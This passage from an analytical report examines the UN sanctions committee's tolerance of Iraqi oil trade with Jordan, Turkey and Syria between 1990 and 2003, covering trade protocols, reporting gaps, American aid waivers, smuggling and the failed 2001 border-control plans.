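Saudi Arabia was the obvious replacement, but it stopped supplying oil to Jordan in September 1990. That month the 661 Committee asked for an assessment of Jordan's difficulties and appealed for help, but did not decide whether to grant the waiver. In October Jordan told the UN that it would keep importing Iraqi oil until it had an alternative. It added that Iraq would receive no money, because the value of the oil would be deducted from Iraq's debt to Jordan.

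Jordan therefore imported the oil for months without any decision from the committee. In January 1991 the British and American members suggested that the UN monitor the border. Jordan welcomed further visits by a UN official, but the Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign that anyone set up a monitoring system. Late that month, during the war with Iraq, American aircraft bombed five tanker trucks carrying oil to Jordan. Jordan's foreign minister claimed his country had authority to import the oil. The US State Department answered that the trade clearly violated the embargo and that the committee had never approved an exception.

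### What "taking note" meant

In May 1991 Jordan wrote to the committee again to say it would keep importing Iraqi oil, deduct the cost from Iraq's debt to Jordan, and report the quantities, values and dates every month. On 21 May the chairman proposed that the committee "take note" of the imports until Jordan could arrange supplies from elsewhere. Nobody objected or commented, so the proposal passed.

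The chairman's letter to Jordan the next day repeated the condition about other supplies but did not mention the debt or the monthly reports. The committee also set no limit on how much oil Jordan could buy and no date for reviewing the decision.

Governments with opposite views of the trade could all accept the phrase "took note". Most officials the Independent Inquiry Committee later interviewed thought the 661 Committee had informally condoned the trade. A Norwegian official said it was not smuggling, because the 661 Committee had taken note of it. A Russian official believed that Jordan had won an exemption under Article 50, although the committee never granted one. A German official called the trade illegal but said governments generally accepted it by 1994.

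In June 1997, when Jordan asked to import the oil by sea instead of by truck, committee members argued about what "taking note" of the imports meant. France reasoned that the committee had approved the imports, or at least taken note of them, so the means of transport was secondary. The United States replied that taking note did not imply approval, and doubted that the committee had the authority to approve the trade. Britain warned that even considering the request would amount to tacit approval and raise questions that members had put aside for years. It wanted the existing imports to stay as they were. The committee did not reach a consensus, so the request failed and Jordan kept importing the oil by truck.

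The arrangement was hard to change because the consensus rule let any member block either a formal waiver or an attempt to stop the trade. Diplomats often said the United States was protecting the arrangement. A second German official said his government had assumed that Washington and Amman had settled the matter between themselves, and a former American official told the inquiry that his government had "formally blessed" the trade.

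### How the oil protocols worked

Iraq and Jordan set the terms in trade protocols, which the two governments had been making since 1983 and renegotiated every year. Iraqi officials told the inquiry that from 1991 to 1993 Iraq supplied 33,000 barrels of crude a day free and sold any further oil at about $16 a barrel. From 1994, they said, half the oil was free and Jordan bought the rest at a discount, on condition that Iraq's revenue stayed between roughly $200 million and $300 million. Jordan's government confirmed the arrangement that began in 1994.

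Jordan paid for its share of the oil through an account at its own central bank. If, for example, it received oil with an agreed value of $1 million, it credited that sum to the account. Iraq could then order $200,000 of medicine from a Jordanian company and give the company a voucher. The central bank paid the company $200,000 for the voucher, leaving $800,000 for Iraq's next orders.

The vouchers also benefited Jordan by requiring Iraq to spend the money with Jordanian suppliers, and they made it harder for Iraq to turn the oil into cash. But Iraq chose what to buy and, unlike under the Oil-for-Food Programme, no UN body approved or inspected the goods.

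It is unclear how much Iraq bought from Jordan in return for the oil. Iraqi officials told the inquiry that these imports were worth $451 million. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-sponsored team that studied Iraq's weapons and finances after the invasion, put the total at almost $4 billion, including goods that Jordan had imported and resold. The larger figure is more plausible for the whole period, because the group estimated that Iraq had earned $4.4 billion under the protocols and had only $444 million left in its trade account in March 2003. The officials' figure may cover a much shorter period.

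Under new terms in 2002, Iraq began to take 40 percent of the revenue in cash and only the remaining 60 percent in goods. That March, two senior officials of Iraq's state oil marketing company opened an account in their own names at the Jordan National Bank. Jordan's finance ministry and central bank deposited more than €5.1 million in it between September 2002 and January 2003. Another €12.3 million arrived in February from a source that the Independent Inquiry Committee could not identify, and nobody told the 661 Committee about any of these payments.

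The Iraq Survey Group found only $6.2 million worth of contracts on the 60/40 terms, and thought they might not have been part of the protocol. Cash was therefore probably a small part of the trade, but paying it contradicted Jordan's 1990 assurance that it would transfer no money to Iraq.

### What the cheap oil was worth

To illustrate the subsidy, suppose Jordan imported 70,000 barrels a day when the market price was $20 a barrel. Half was free, and the other half cost $5.50 a barrel less than the market price. That discount is the midpoint of the $5–6 range reported in 2002 by the Coalition for International Justice, an American non-governmental organisation.

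| | Barrels a year (million) | Saving per barrel | Saving a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free oil | 12.8 | $20.00 | 256 |
| Discounted oil | 12.8 | $5.50 | 70 |
| Total | 25.6 | | 326 |

A subsidy of $326 million would have covered a little over a fifth of the $1.5 billion a year that Jordan claimed to be losing. It would also have exceeded the roughly $200 million a year in cheap oil and aid that Saudi Arabia had withdrawn.

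However, the "free" oil may not have been free. In January 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said Iraq had taken goods and services in return for it. If these were worth as much as the oil, the subsidy was only the $70 million discount, but if they were worth half as much, it was about $198 million.

The agreement for 2003 offers a partial check. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Translations of Iraq's Bilateral Trade Protocols*, Saddam Hussein granted Jordan $300 million, which Iraq would deduct from the oil bill in monthly instalments of $25 million. Jordan would pay the European price for Iraqi crude, minus 95 cents a barrel for transport and minus 40 percent of any amount above $20. At $26 a barrel, roughly the price of Iraqi oil in February 2003, the discount above $20 would save Jordan $2.40 a barrel, or about $72 million on the planned 4.04 million tons (about 30 million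 barrels). With the grant, the subsidy would be about $372 million, fairly close to the illustration. The agreement also mentions a further "special reduction" of unstated size.

Because the benefit came from Iraq, Iraq could also take it away at will. *Dancing with Saddam* (Schenker 2003) describes how Iraq raised its price from $19 to $21 a barrel in 2001. Jordan's government planned to charge drivers 20 percent more for petrol, but feared riots and chose a 13 percent sales tax instead. Schenker estimates that the price rise added $170 million to the budget deficit. That seems too high, since even at 100,000 barrels a day an extra $2 a barrel costs $73 million a year. But even the smaller sum would have been a problem for a poor country trying to meet the terms of an IMF programme.

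### What Jordan reported to the UN

Jordan sent the 661 Committee 24 reports on its oil imports between May 1991 and June 1994. It also sent trade statistics to a different part of the UN for Comtrade, a public database. Iraq's state oil company kept a third set of figures. The Independent Inquiry Committee later confirmed that Jordan's two sets did not match.

| Jordan's oil imports from Iraq ($ million) | Reported to the 661 Committee | Reported to Comtrade | Iraqi company records |
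|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 135 | 269 | 334 |
| 1992 | 256 | 426 | 472 |
| 1993 | 249 | 438 | 405 |
| 1994 | 373 | 407 | 378 |

For the first three years, Jordan reported $640 million of oil purchases to the committee and $1,133 million to the database. Part of the gap in 1991 and 1992 arose because Jordan reported to the committee on only six of the twelve months from August 1991. But Jordan reported on every month of 1993, and its total for the committee was still almost $190 million lower than the database figure.

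Paul Conlon, a UN official who worked for the sanctions committee, described the discrepancy in a memorandum in December 1993. He had allowed for the missing months and still found a gap. Conlon also tested Jordan's claim that the oil only reduced an old debt. He put the debt at about $238 million, which Jordan's reported imports would have paid off by April 1992. He concluded that the trade was earning currency for Iraq from then on.

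Conlon later told the inquiry that the debt calculation was "highly speculative". The Iraq Survey Group instead estimated that Iraq's debt to Jordan grew by $1 billion between 1991 and 1995 because Iraq was importing more than its oil paid for. Either way, Jordan was doing more than collecting an old debt. In January 1994 its prime minister told reporters that Jordan exported humanitarian goods to pay for the oil.

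The memorandum reached the 661 Committee's chairman and the French, British and American representatives. Conlon warned them that any careful researcher could find the same discrepancies in public data, and that the committee was damaging its standing by accepting such reports without question. The committee's meeting records show no discussion of the memorandum. In April 1994 Conlon took his concerns to a reporter, and after leaving the UN he returned to the subject in *How Legal Are Jordan's Oil Imports From Iraq?* (1996).

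The figures also mattered for Jordan's claim to compensation. In early 1994 its government asked the committee to compensate it for all its direct and indirect losses from the sanctions. That May the American representative asked for the total volume and value of the oil, and said Jordan could have recovered many of its losses through these purchases. He was right that a fair estimate of Jordan's net loss would have to subtract the subsidy, but the committee never made such an estimate.

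Jordan then stopped reporting for more than two years. Its last report before the gap arrived in October 1994 and covered that June. The committee noticed the lapse in May 1995, and the chairman asked Jordan about it in December 1996. In March 1997 Jordan sent figures for 1994 to 1996, some of which contradicted its own earlier reports, and the American representative thanked it for "very useful information". A report on 1997 and 1998 followed in April 1999, and this one agreed with the database. The inquiry found no reports for the last four years of the sanctions.

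The trade had outgrown its original purpose. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Jordan's crude imports from Iraq rose from about 45,000 barrels a day in 1990 to 79,000 in 2002. Jordan may have needed more oil as its economy grew, but the 661 Committee had no limit to judge the increase against.

### Inspections at Aqaba

Many of the goods that Iraq imported came through Jordan's port of Aqaba. A multinational naval force stopped ships on their way there to look for sanctions violations, and Jordan objected strongly. Jordan hired the British firm Lloyd's Register, with the 661 Committee's approval, to inspect cargo in the port instead. The inspections began in August 1994. Lloyd's had inspectors on duty day and night, with access to the whole port, and the committee received their reports.

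The inspectors were effective only if the rules were strict. In 1995 Lloyd's told the 661 Committee that Jordan was letting food through to Iraq without notifying the UN. The committee accepted a British suggestion to let Lloyd's release food without prior approval. But Jordanian customs officers counted alcohol and tobacco as food, so over about three months in 2000 Lloyd's released more than four million cigarettes, 1.5 million litres of beer and 700,000 bottles of whiskey to Iraq. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no response from the 661 Committee.

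Jordan ended the contract in December 2000 and promised to hire a cheaper firm. In March 2001 the chairman told members that Jordan had chosen a French company and would soon send details. By June he had heard nothing more, and the committee never raised the matter again.

### American aid waivers

American law prohibited aid to countries that did not comply with the sanctions on Iraq, unless the president decided that the aid was in the national interest. The United States used this exception for Jordan every year from 1991 to 2002. It gave Jordan at least $2.4 billion between 1991 and 2003, including $980 million in 2003. That leaves about $1.4 billion for the previous twelve years, or less than $120 million a year. If Jordan really paid nothing for most of the oil described as free, Iraq's subsidy was worth more to it in a typical year than American aid.

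The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) explains that Washington regarded Jordan's economy as dependent on the discounted oil and wanted to keep Jordan's support for the other sanctions and for the Middle East peace process. MEED's *Financing a weapons programme* reports a more critical view from the Coalition for International Justice, which held that the United States and Britain were unwilling to press Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates because they needed those countries' political support.

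Washington could have used the annual waiver as an incentive by asking Jordan for complete oil figures or inspections at the land border before releasing the money each year. When the State Department waived the ban on $196.6 million of aid for 1999, it acknowledged the oil imports and described the aid as support for Jordan's enforcement of the sanctions. Jordan stopped sending reports that year, but the waivers continued.

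### The tankers at Khor al-Amaya

In February and March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, seven tankers loaded 7.7 million barrels of oil at Khor al-Amaya, an Iraqi terminal in the Persian Gulf that the UN had not authorised for exports. A Jordanian company called Millennium bought the oil under a power of attorney from Jordan's energy minister. It paid Iraq about $54 million, or $7 a barrel. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimates that the oil would have earned the UN escrow account about $200 million, and calls these shipments the largest series of smuggling transactions during the Oil-for-Food Programme.

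The American navy had a leading role in the force that intercepted smugglers in the Gulf, but the tankers passed without trouble. Records of the American firm that chartered them show that it had cleared the ships with an American officer in the force. The officer told the inquiry he did not remember this. UN inspectors at the neighbouring terminal reported the first loading within days, and The Wall Street Journal published the story on 21 February. A spokesman for the American ambassador to the UN called the shipments "immoral". Millennium kept loading for almost another month. The State Department later described American actions as consistent with its general policy.

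Jordan's ministers assured a shipowner in writing that the cargo was lawful under UN rules, and participants in the deal argued that the trade protocol covered it. Minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations disagreed. The protocol was for oil trucked into Jordan for its own use, while six of the seven cargoes were for sale in Egypt. The staff also argued that the protocol price would have been at least $11 a barrel, but they seem to have applied the 40 percent discount to the whole price instead of only the part above $20. Applied correctly, at a market price of $26, the formula gives $22.65 before the grant, more than three times what Millennium paid, which strengthens the staff's case.

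The shipments were supposedly meant to give Jordan a reserve of oil for the war, which would have been a reasonable precaution for a country about to lose its only supplier. But the inquiry could not confirm that any of the oil was sold in Jordan, and the profit from reselling it was largely unrelated to Jordan's losses from sanctions.

### The case for and against the exception

Supporters of the exception could point out that Jordan had no alternative supplier. British officials tried to persuade Saudi Arabia to sell Jordan oil at a discount, but the Saudis refused. In August 1995 an American envoy reportedly asked Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to supply Jordan, but Jordan kept buying from Iraq. Cutting off Iraqi oil without a replacement could have caused a crisis in a weak state that lay between Iraq and Israel and whose population largely sympathised with Iraq.

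Jordan also helped in ways that a ruined or hostile neighbour might not have. It signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1994, and a year later it sheltered Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel. The Independent Inquiry Committee considers his defection significant in Iraq's decision to accept the Oil-for-Food Programme. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that, despite the leaks, many experts judged that the sanctions achieved their main aim of preventing Iraq from rearming.

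This defence is strongest for the years before the Programme and for the amount of oil Jordan originally asked to buy. The permit lowered Jordan's net loss, which should have made it easier for Jordan to enforce the other sanctions. But nobody monitored the land border, and the inspectors at Aqaba let through whatever Jordan defined as food, so it is impossible to know how much the cheap oil improved enforcement.

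Iraq earned $12.8 billion in illicit income between 1990 and 2003, according to the inquiry's figures as presented by the Congressional Research Service. Jordan accounted for $6.0 billion (47 percent) of this, including $2.6 billion before the Programme began, when Iraq had no comparable income from its other neighbours. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that trade with Jordan "ensured the Regime's financial survival" in those years.

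These totals overstate the money Saddam Hussein could spend as he chose. They include the oil that Iraq described as free, and Iraq had to spend most of its earnings through Jordanian suppliers. Some of what it bought was food and medicine that the sanctions allowed. But even lawful imports helped the government stay in power and saved it money it could use elsewhere.

The second charge is that the exception encouraged other states to seek similar arrangements. Turkey asked for equal treatment in 1996, and Turkey and Syria signed protocols with Iraq in 2000. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) lists further requests from 2002. India invoked Article 50 to propose trading wheat for Iraqi oil, and Uganda wanted to barter farm products. The committee could not agree on India's request and told Uganda that the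 resolutions did not allow such a trade. Tunisia asked the Council to take note of $7 billion in losses, without result. Jordan continued to import Iraqi oil throughout this period.

The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that the Council's inaction emboldened Iraq and its neighbours to formalise and expand their trade. The order of events fits this but does not prove that Jordan's example was decisive. Syria and Turkey could buy Iraqi oil for about $6 a barrel less than the UN price, which was reason enough to trade. Jordan's exception probably mattered more by making it harder for Washington and London to object. Jordan also learned from the others, and its 60/40 split between goods and cash in 2002 matched the terms Syria already had.

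From 1996 the UN could have given Jordan the same subsidy without letting Iraq control the money. In the illustration, Jordan would have paid the full market price of $511 million a year into the escrow account and received a rebate of $326 million. Its net cost for the oil would have been no higher, and the remaining $185 million a year would have been available to buy approved goods for Iraqis. The UN could also have withheld the rebate if Jordan stopped reporting or refused inspections.

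Iraq might have refused to deliver oil on those terms, and Jordanian exporters would have lost a customer that had to buy from them. But Resolution 986, which created the Programme, did not address the trade. An American official told the inquiry that nobody could expect Jordan to choose to pay more by joining the Programme, and a British official said the decision to leave the trade out was political.

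## Turkey's refused claim and the tolerated border trade

In August 1996 Turkey asked the 661 Committee for permission to import Iraqi oil as Jordan did. The committee put off a decision for more than three years and never approved the request. Turkey received two partial substitutes. It earned legal fees when Iraqi oil began to flow through its pipeline again, and its truckers ran an illegal fuel trade that the committee's members knew about and did not stop.

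### What Turkey lost

Before the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq took about 8 percent of Turkey's exports and supplied some 60 percent of its oil, according to Turkish and press figures collected by the Independent Inquiry Committee. The sanctions put more than $2 billion a year in trade at risk and stopped the pipeline fees. They also took away much of the haulage work in the south-east, a poor region on the Iraqi border where the government was fighting a Kurdish insurgency.

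Some of this trade had grown out of the Iran-Iraq War, which closed Iraq's Persian Gulf ports. Turkish exports to Iraq rose from $135 million in 1980 to $1 billion in 1985, according to the Coalition for International Justice's *Sources of Revenue for Saddam & Sons* (2002). When the war ended in 1988, Iraq began to use the Gulf again and traffic through Turkey fell. The coalition therefore called a later Turkish claim of $40 billion "grossly inflated". The objection is sound in principle, since a fair estimate has to be based on what Turkey would have sold to an Iraq at peace. But total trade was still $2.1 billion in 1989, the first full year of peace, so the boom had not collapsed by the time the sanctions began.

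### Why the request came so late

Turkey did not invoke Article 50 in 1990, when donors outside the UN were already offering it money. It first tried to recover its losses in other ways. In October 1991 the UN was planning an early version of the Oil-for-Food Programme, with $1.6 billion of oil sales over six months. Turkey asked for $264 million of that, more than 16 percent, to cover transit fees and the cost of restarting the pipeline (Vielvoye, *Turkey's Iraq Gambit*, 1991). Iraq rejected the UN scheme, so Turkey got nothing. Two years later its prime minister, Tansu Çiller, called for an end to the oil embargo because of Turkey's losses (MEES, *Turkey Calls For Lifting Of Oil Sanctions Against Iraq*, 1993).

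Iraq accepted the Oil-for-Food Programme in May 1996, and by that summer Turkey had a new coalition government led by Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist. On 30 July the government asked parliament to let allied aircraft keep using Turkish bases to protect the Kurds of northern Iraq, a policy Erbakan's party had opposed. Erbakan claimed that in exchange Turkey would be allowed as much trade with Iraq as Jordan, according to MEED's *Mandate extended for Iraq protection force* (1996). The foreign ministry then announced that it would seek the same special permission as Jordan, because Turkey was also a neighbour of Iraq and had lost as much (MEES's *Turkey To Ask UN For Special Permission To Buy Iraqi Oil* (1996)).

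Turkey's note reached the committee on 5 August, six days after the vote. The timing suggests that the government wanted to show voters a benefit from an unpopular decision. If American officials had promised to support the request, they broke that promise, because the American delegation became its main opponent.

### How the committee avoided a decision

Turkey asked to import Iraqi oil and suggested paying for it by reducing Iraq's debt to Turkey. Jordan had described its own imports the same way. The committee's chairman, Tono Eitel of Germany, said on 28 August that the request had met with "much sympathy", but several members had noted that the Oil-for-Food Programme was about to begin (United Nations (1996)). According to MEES's *UN Postpones Action On Turkey's Request For Iraqi Oil Sanctions Exemption* (1996), the committee first wanted to see whether the Programme would meet Turkey's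 needs. Members also worried about setting a precedent for other states.

The Independent Inquiry Committee traced what happened next through the records of the meetings:

- In January 1997, with the Programme running, the United States wanted to keep deferring the request until the process was complete.
- In February it proposed taking the item off the agenda. Nobody objected except Turkey, and in March the committee kept the item to show that it was "responsive to the requests of countries".
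- In February 1998 France suggested a study of how the sanctions had affected all of Iraq's neighbours. Bahrain and China agreed. The United States and Britain objected, and the Americans argued that the committee had no authority to exempt Turkey anyway. In June the committee dropped the idea.
- In April 1999 Turkey renewed its request, with French encouragement, and raised its estimate of its losses to $35 billion. France wanted to invite Turkey's ambassador to speak. The American representative answered that he had long had instructions to oppose the request.

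By January 2000 the committee still could not agree on the invitation, and the item later disappeared from the agenda. An American representative recalled that the committee had sent Turkey a letter of refusal, but the inquiry could not find it.

The committee had reasonable grounds for treating Turkey differently from Jordan. Turkey had managed for six years without most of its Iraqi oil, so it could not argue that it had no other supplier. It could also buy oil lawfully through the Programme, which did not exist when the committee took note of Jordan's imports in 1991. But the American argument about authority applied equally to Jordan. To give reasons for refusing Turkey, members would have had to explain why Jordan could go on importing, which the United States and Britain did not want to discuss.

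### The pipeline fees

Resolution 986 gave Turkey some relief without mentioning compensation. It required Iraq to send most of its Oil-for-Food exports through the pipeline to Turkey's Mediterranean coast, and allowed Turkey to import enough Iraqi oil to cover the transit fees. Iraq could exceed its export ceiling to pay these fees, so the fees did not reduce the money available for food and medicine (Congressional Research Service).

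At about $48 million for 90 days, or $195 million a year, the fees covered only a small part of Turkey's losses.

| Measure of Turkey's yearly loss | Loss a year | Share covered by the fees |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey's claim for 1990 to mid-1996 ($27.3 billion) | $4.5 billion | 4% |
| Increase in the claim from mid-1996 to April 1999 ($7.7 billion) | $2.8 billion | 7% |
| Rough upper limit for trade and pipeline losses, calculated earlier | $1.2 billion | 16% |

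Turkey told the committee in 1999 that its income from the Programme was "negligible in alleviating Turkey's losses". This was true on Turkey's own figures, and even on the lowest estimate of the loss, the fees covered only about a sixth of it. The March 2002 agreement kept the fee at the same daily rate, although Iraq was by then selling almost twice as much oil through the Programme as at the start.

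The fees paid Turkey for a service it had sold to Iraq before the sanctions. They ended one of Turkey's losses but did not make up for the others. They gave Turkey a reason to support the lawful export route, but the UN never made them conditional on what Turkey did at the border, where a second oil trade was growing.

### Fuel trucks through the Kurdish region

In the spring of 1991 Iraq's government crushed a Kurdish uprising, and about 1.5 million people fled towards Turkey and Iran. The United States, Britain and France then forced Iraqi troops out of part of the north. Within days of the refugees' return, trucks were again carrying Iraqi fuel to Turkey, in improvised tanks strapped under the chassis or hidden beneath the flatbed. The Coalition for International Justice found that some drivers overfilled their tanks so badly that spilled fuel made the road impassable. By the end of 1991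 as many as 600 trucks a day were taking fuel out of Iraq and bringing food back.

The diesel passed through several hands:

1. Iraq's state oil company sold it cheaply to Iraqi firms, which from 1993 were under the control of Saddam Hussein's son Uday.
2. These firms delivered it to depots in the area held by the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), one of the two main Kurdish parties in northern Iraq.
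3. Turkish drivers bought it there, paid a tax to the KDP and drove it across the border at Habur.
4. Turkey charged much less than its normal fuel taxes, so the diesel could sell for less than other imports and still leave a profit.

Turkey intended the cheap diesel for the south-east, but traders sold it across the country. By 1997 it made up nearly a quarter of the Turkish diesel market. The coalition used press reports to estimate who earned what in 1998, when about 50,000 barrels a day crossed the border.

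| | Estimated revenue from diesel in 1998 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Turkish truckers and retailers | 555 |
| KDP authorities | 93 |
| Kurdish companies | 82 |
| Uday Hussein's companies | 55 |
| Iraqi government | 46 |

On these figures, Turkish businesses kept two thirds of the money, and Iraqis close to Saddam Hussein kept about an eighth, or $101 million. The $101 million is consistent with a White House estimate from the same year that smuggling into Turkey was worth about $100 million.

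The trade did less for Turkey as a whole than the table suggests. Much of the truckers' and retailers' margin was tax that the Turkish treasury chose not to collect, so the treasury was in effect subsidising the border region. A 1997 Reuters report put the cost of the smuggling to Turkey at $750 million a year. The trade may still have helped people in the region more than foreign aid to the central government would have, since the money went directly to drivers, mechanics and shopkeepers who had lost their livelihoods. Up to 45,000 truckers used the route at one point, and a local business leader warned that men without work would join the insurgency.

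Others feared that the trade was funding the insurgency, and Turkish oil executives alleged that its profits went to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the armed group behind the fighting. From September 1999 the government made all drivers deliver to one state-run depot, registered and taxed them, and in practice restricted each to one trip every three or four months. It collected $74 million in taxes in the first three months.

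### Why the enforcers left it alone

The committee's members knew about the trucks. A Norwegian diplomat told the Independent Inquiry Committee that there was a "tacit understanding" that Turkey would have access to oil, and a Portuguese official said that everyone accepted the trade for political reasons.

The United States had the most to lose by objecting. Its aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from Turkish bases, and the KDP depended on the border tax for most of its revenue. A State Department official explained the American attitude to the Kurds' oil income in 2000 by saying "we like the Kurds". Washington also gave Turkey a waiver from its ban on aid to sanctions violators, as it did Jordan. In its December 1998 justification, the State Department admitted that Turkey allowed in a limited amount of Iraqi diesel and that, while most of the goods going the other way were humanitarian,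 "others are not". It also cited Turkey's democratic government and its help with the no-fly zone over northern Iraq.

Tolerating the trade was therefore a side payment to Turkey, but mainly for the use of air bases. It gave Turkey no reason to stop forbidden goods from reaching Iraq, because nobody set a limit on the trade or asked for inspections in return. It also cost Washington little money, because the financial cost fell on Turkey's own treasury, but it weakened the sanctions.

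### The British–Dutch draft of 1999

On 15 April 1999 Britain and the Netherlands proposed making the Turkish trade lawful and putting it under UN control. Iraq would have sold oil to Turkey by road, and independent inspectors would have checked the shipments. Turkish buyers would have paid into a separate escrow account, to be used only for humanitarian goods from Turkey and the costs of monitoring and auditing. Unlike the main escrow account, it would have included no money for victims of the invasion of Kuwait.

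The sponsors revised the draft to win support. In May they added limits on trade volume and offered to consider similar arrangements for other routes. In June they let Iraq and Turkey set their own price, which would have made a discount possible.

Turkey was unhappy with the plan, according to Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the Oil-for-Food Programme. The KDP opposed it openly. Nechirvan Barzani, its leader in the regional government, complained to the British and Dutch prime ministers that the plan would take away his government's only source of money without replacing it. Russia, by contrast, worried that a special programme for the north would give the region a financial basis for separating from Iraq. Russia and China proposed a rival resolution that would have lifted the sanctions once a stronger weapons inspection system was working.

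The sponsors withdrew the plan before the Council adopted its next major resolution on Iraq in December 1999. The following month, Turkey and Iraq signed their own trade protocol. Turkey paid 70 percent of the oil's price into an account for buying Turkish goods. The other 30 percent went to an Iraqi account at a bank in Lebanon and from there to Iraq's central bank.

| | Victims of the invasion | Civilian or other goods | Cash for Iraq | UN control of the goods |
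|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-for-Food Programme in 1999 | $30 million | $66 million, from any country | None | Yes |
| British–Dutch draft | None | Almost $100 million, from Turkey | None | Yes |
| Protocol of 2000 | None | $70 million, from Turkey | $30 million | No |

Turkish exporters would have sold more under the draft than under the protocol. Their government was probably reluctant more because of Iraq and the Kurds. Iraq had little reason to offer cheap oil if it received no cash, and the KDP could obstruct trucks that no longer brought it revenue. The protocol also let Turkish firms sell goods that the UN would not have approved. An Iraqi official told the inquiry that some of these goods were industrial products Iraq could not have bought through the Programme.

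Turkey paid Iraq about $767 million under the protocol between April 2000 and March 2003, or some $256 million a year. That is around two and a half times what the Coalition for International Justice estimated Iraq's rulers earned from the diesel trade in 1998. About 30 percent of the total, or $230 million, was cash. The trade also shifted to Turkey's state refiner, which bought crude oil carried in proper tankers, while Iraq cut back diesel sales in late 2001 and Turkey capped them the next spring. Turkey's government now received most of the benefit that had gone to the south-east, so the trade did much less to help the region the sanctions had hurt most.

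### Syria's pipeline

Syria had a claim too. It had closed its pipeline from Iraq in 1982 and sided with the coalition in 1990, but the sanctions ended a plan under which Iraq would have supplied it with four million barrels of oil a year at less than half price. Syria was among the 21 states that applied under Article 50, and the Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign that the UN's appeal brought it significant help. The Council chose Turkey's pipeline and a terminal in the Gulf as export routes for the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq suggested Syria as a third route in May 1996, but the Council never authorised it.

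Iraq and Syria signed their own protocol in May 2000, four months after the Turkish one. Iraqi workers repaired the pipeline in about twenty days, and oil began to flow on 16 November at roughly 150,000 barrels a day. Syria refined the Iraqi oil for domestic use and exported more of its own oil. It put 60 percent of the payments into an account for buying Syrian goods and gave Iraq the rest in cash. Most of the cash passed through a Beirut bank account in the names of individual Iraqis, so that nobody could freeze it as Iraqi state property.

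Syria paid Iraq more than $2.81 billion for oil by March 2003, nearly four times as much as Turkey did. The Congressional Research Service reports that Syria paid about half the market price, while the Coalition for International Justice puts the discount at $2–6 a barrel. The second estimate is more plausible. Iraq billed Syria $3.13 billion, which works out to about $18 a barrel if Syria took 200,000 barrels a day while the pipeline was open. Oil sold through the Programme in those years averaged $21 a barrel. At that volume, a discount of $2–6 would have saved Syria between $150 million and $440 million a year.

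Britain asked for an urgent committee meeting on 21 November 2000, and wanted the chairman to write to Syria for an explanation. The committee met four times before it discussed the pipeline. On 21 December Russia objected that "a question was halfway to an accusation". France wanted a report on every violation of the sanctions, and Russia warned against a double standard. The chairman complained that three of the Council's five permanent members were objecting to a mere request for information, though China then said it had no objection. In February 2001 Russia said it was hypocritical to write only to Syria.

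The United States could not easily answer this, because supporting an inquiry into all of Iraq's neighbours would have exposed Jordan and Turkey, whose trade with Iraq it excused every year. Bart Stupak, a Democratic congressman, made the same point in a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005). He said other members had refused to write to Syria because the United States would not discuss Iraq's openly illegal trade with these two American allies.

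Syria might well have opened the pipeline even if the Council had stopped the trade with Jordan and Turkey. The oil was cheap, relations with Iraq were improving, and France and Russia had each won about $2 billion of Oil-for-Food contracts by mid-2000, which gave them their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Baghdad. But the Council's tolerance of the two earlier cases gave them a convenient and accurate argument.

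### The "smart sanctions" plan of 2001

Britain and the United States soon offered to treat all the neighbours alike. US Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to ease the limits on civilian goods for Iraq in return for UN control of its border trade. He visited Syria in February 2001 and said that President Bashar al-Assad had promised three times to put the pipeline under the Programme.

The British draft of 22 May 2001 set out how the border trade would work:

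- Iraq could sell each neighbour up to 150,000 barrels a day through approved crossings, with UN staff monitoring them.
- The two governments would set the price and report it to the UN.
- The neighbour could pay in goods, or put money into a national escrow account that Iraq could spend only on that neighbour's products.
- The Secretary-General would approve exports to Iraq, and weapons materials would remain banned.

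This was a generous offer. At $18 a barrel, 150,000 barrels a day would have been worth almost $1 billion a year, and Iraq would have had to spend all of it in the country that bought the oil. Turkey was then importing only about 70,000 barrels of crude a day outside the Programme. In June Britain went further and dropped UN oversight of the national accounts.

The neighbours still refused. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, reportedly told a senior Turkish diplomat that Turkey would "suffer severe consequences" if it carried out the plan, and Iraq put similar pressure on Jordan and Syria. Jordan's prime minister told the UN that the draft threatened his country's national security. Assad objected that checkpoints would violate Syrian sovereignty and warned that the new system would not be implemented.

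Iraq's threat was credible because Iraq supplied the cheap oil and could cut it off. The UN could authorise the trade but could not make Iraq deliver. A commitment from donors to replace the oil would have answered this fear, but the Independent Inquiry Committee lists none among the main terms of the draft. The neighbours also gave up little by refusing, because nobody had punished them for trading outside the Programme, so pF in the earlier inequality was close to zero. For governments that already had cheap oil, lawful trade with inspections was no better than unlawful trade without them.

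At Council meetings on 26 and 28 June, Norway and Singapore joined the United States in supporting the border provisions. Jordan and Turkey spoke against them. Russia, France and China had strong reservations about regulating the trade without the neighbours' agreement. Only months earlier, France and Russia had insisted on dealing with all the neighbours together. Their reluctance to support a plan that did so suggests that fairness to Syria had not been their only concern, although the neighbours' opposition also gave them reason to doubt the plan would work. Britain dropped the proposal before a vote.

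Syria joined the Security Council in January 2002 and could block any decision of the 661 Committee on its own. It denied that oil was flowing through the pipeline. That October, the United States pointed out that Syria was exporting over 200,000 barrels a day more than its own production and consumption allowed. Russia replied that the only reliable information came from Syria, and the committee never discussed the pipeline again.

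The Council had meanwhile adopted part of Powell's plan. In May 2002 Resolution 1409 made it easier for Iraq to import civilian goods but left out the border controls, largely because the neighbours opposed them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States and Britain had thus eased civilian imports without getting the control of the border trade that they had hoped for in return.

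## Exemptions for dependent neighbours in the Iran and Russia sanctions

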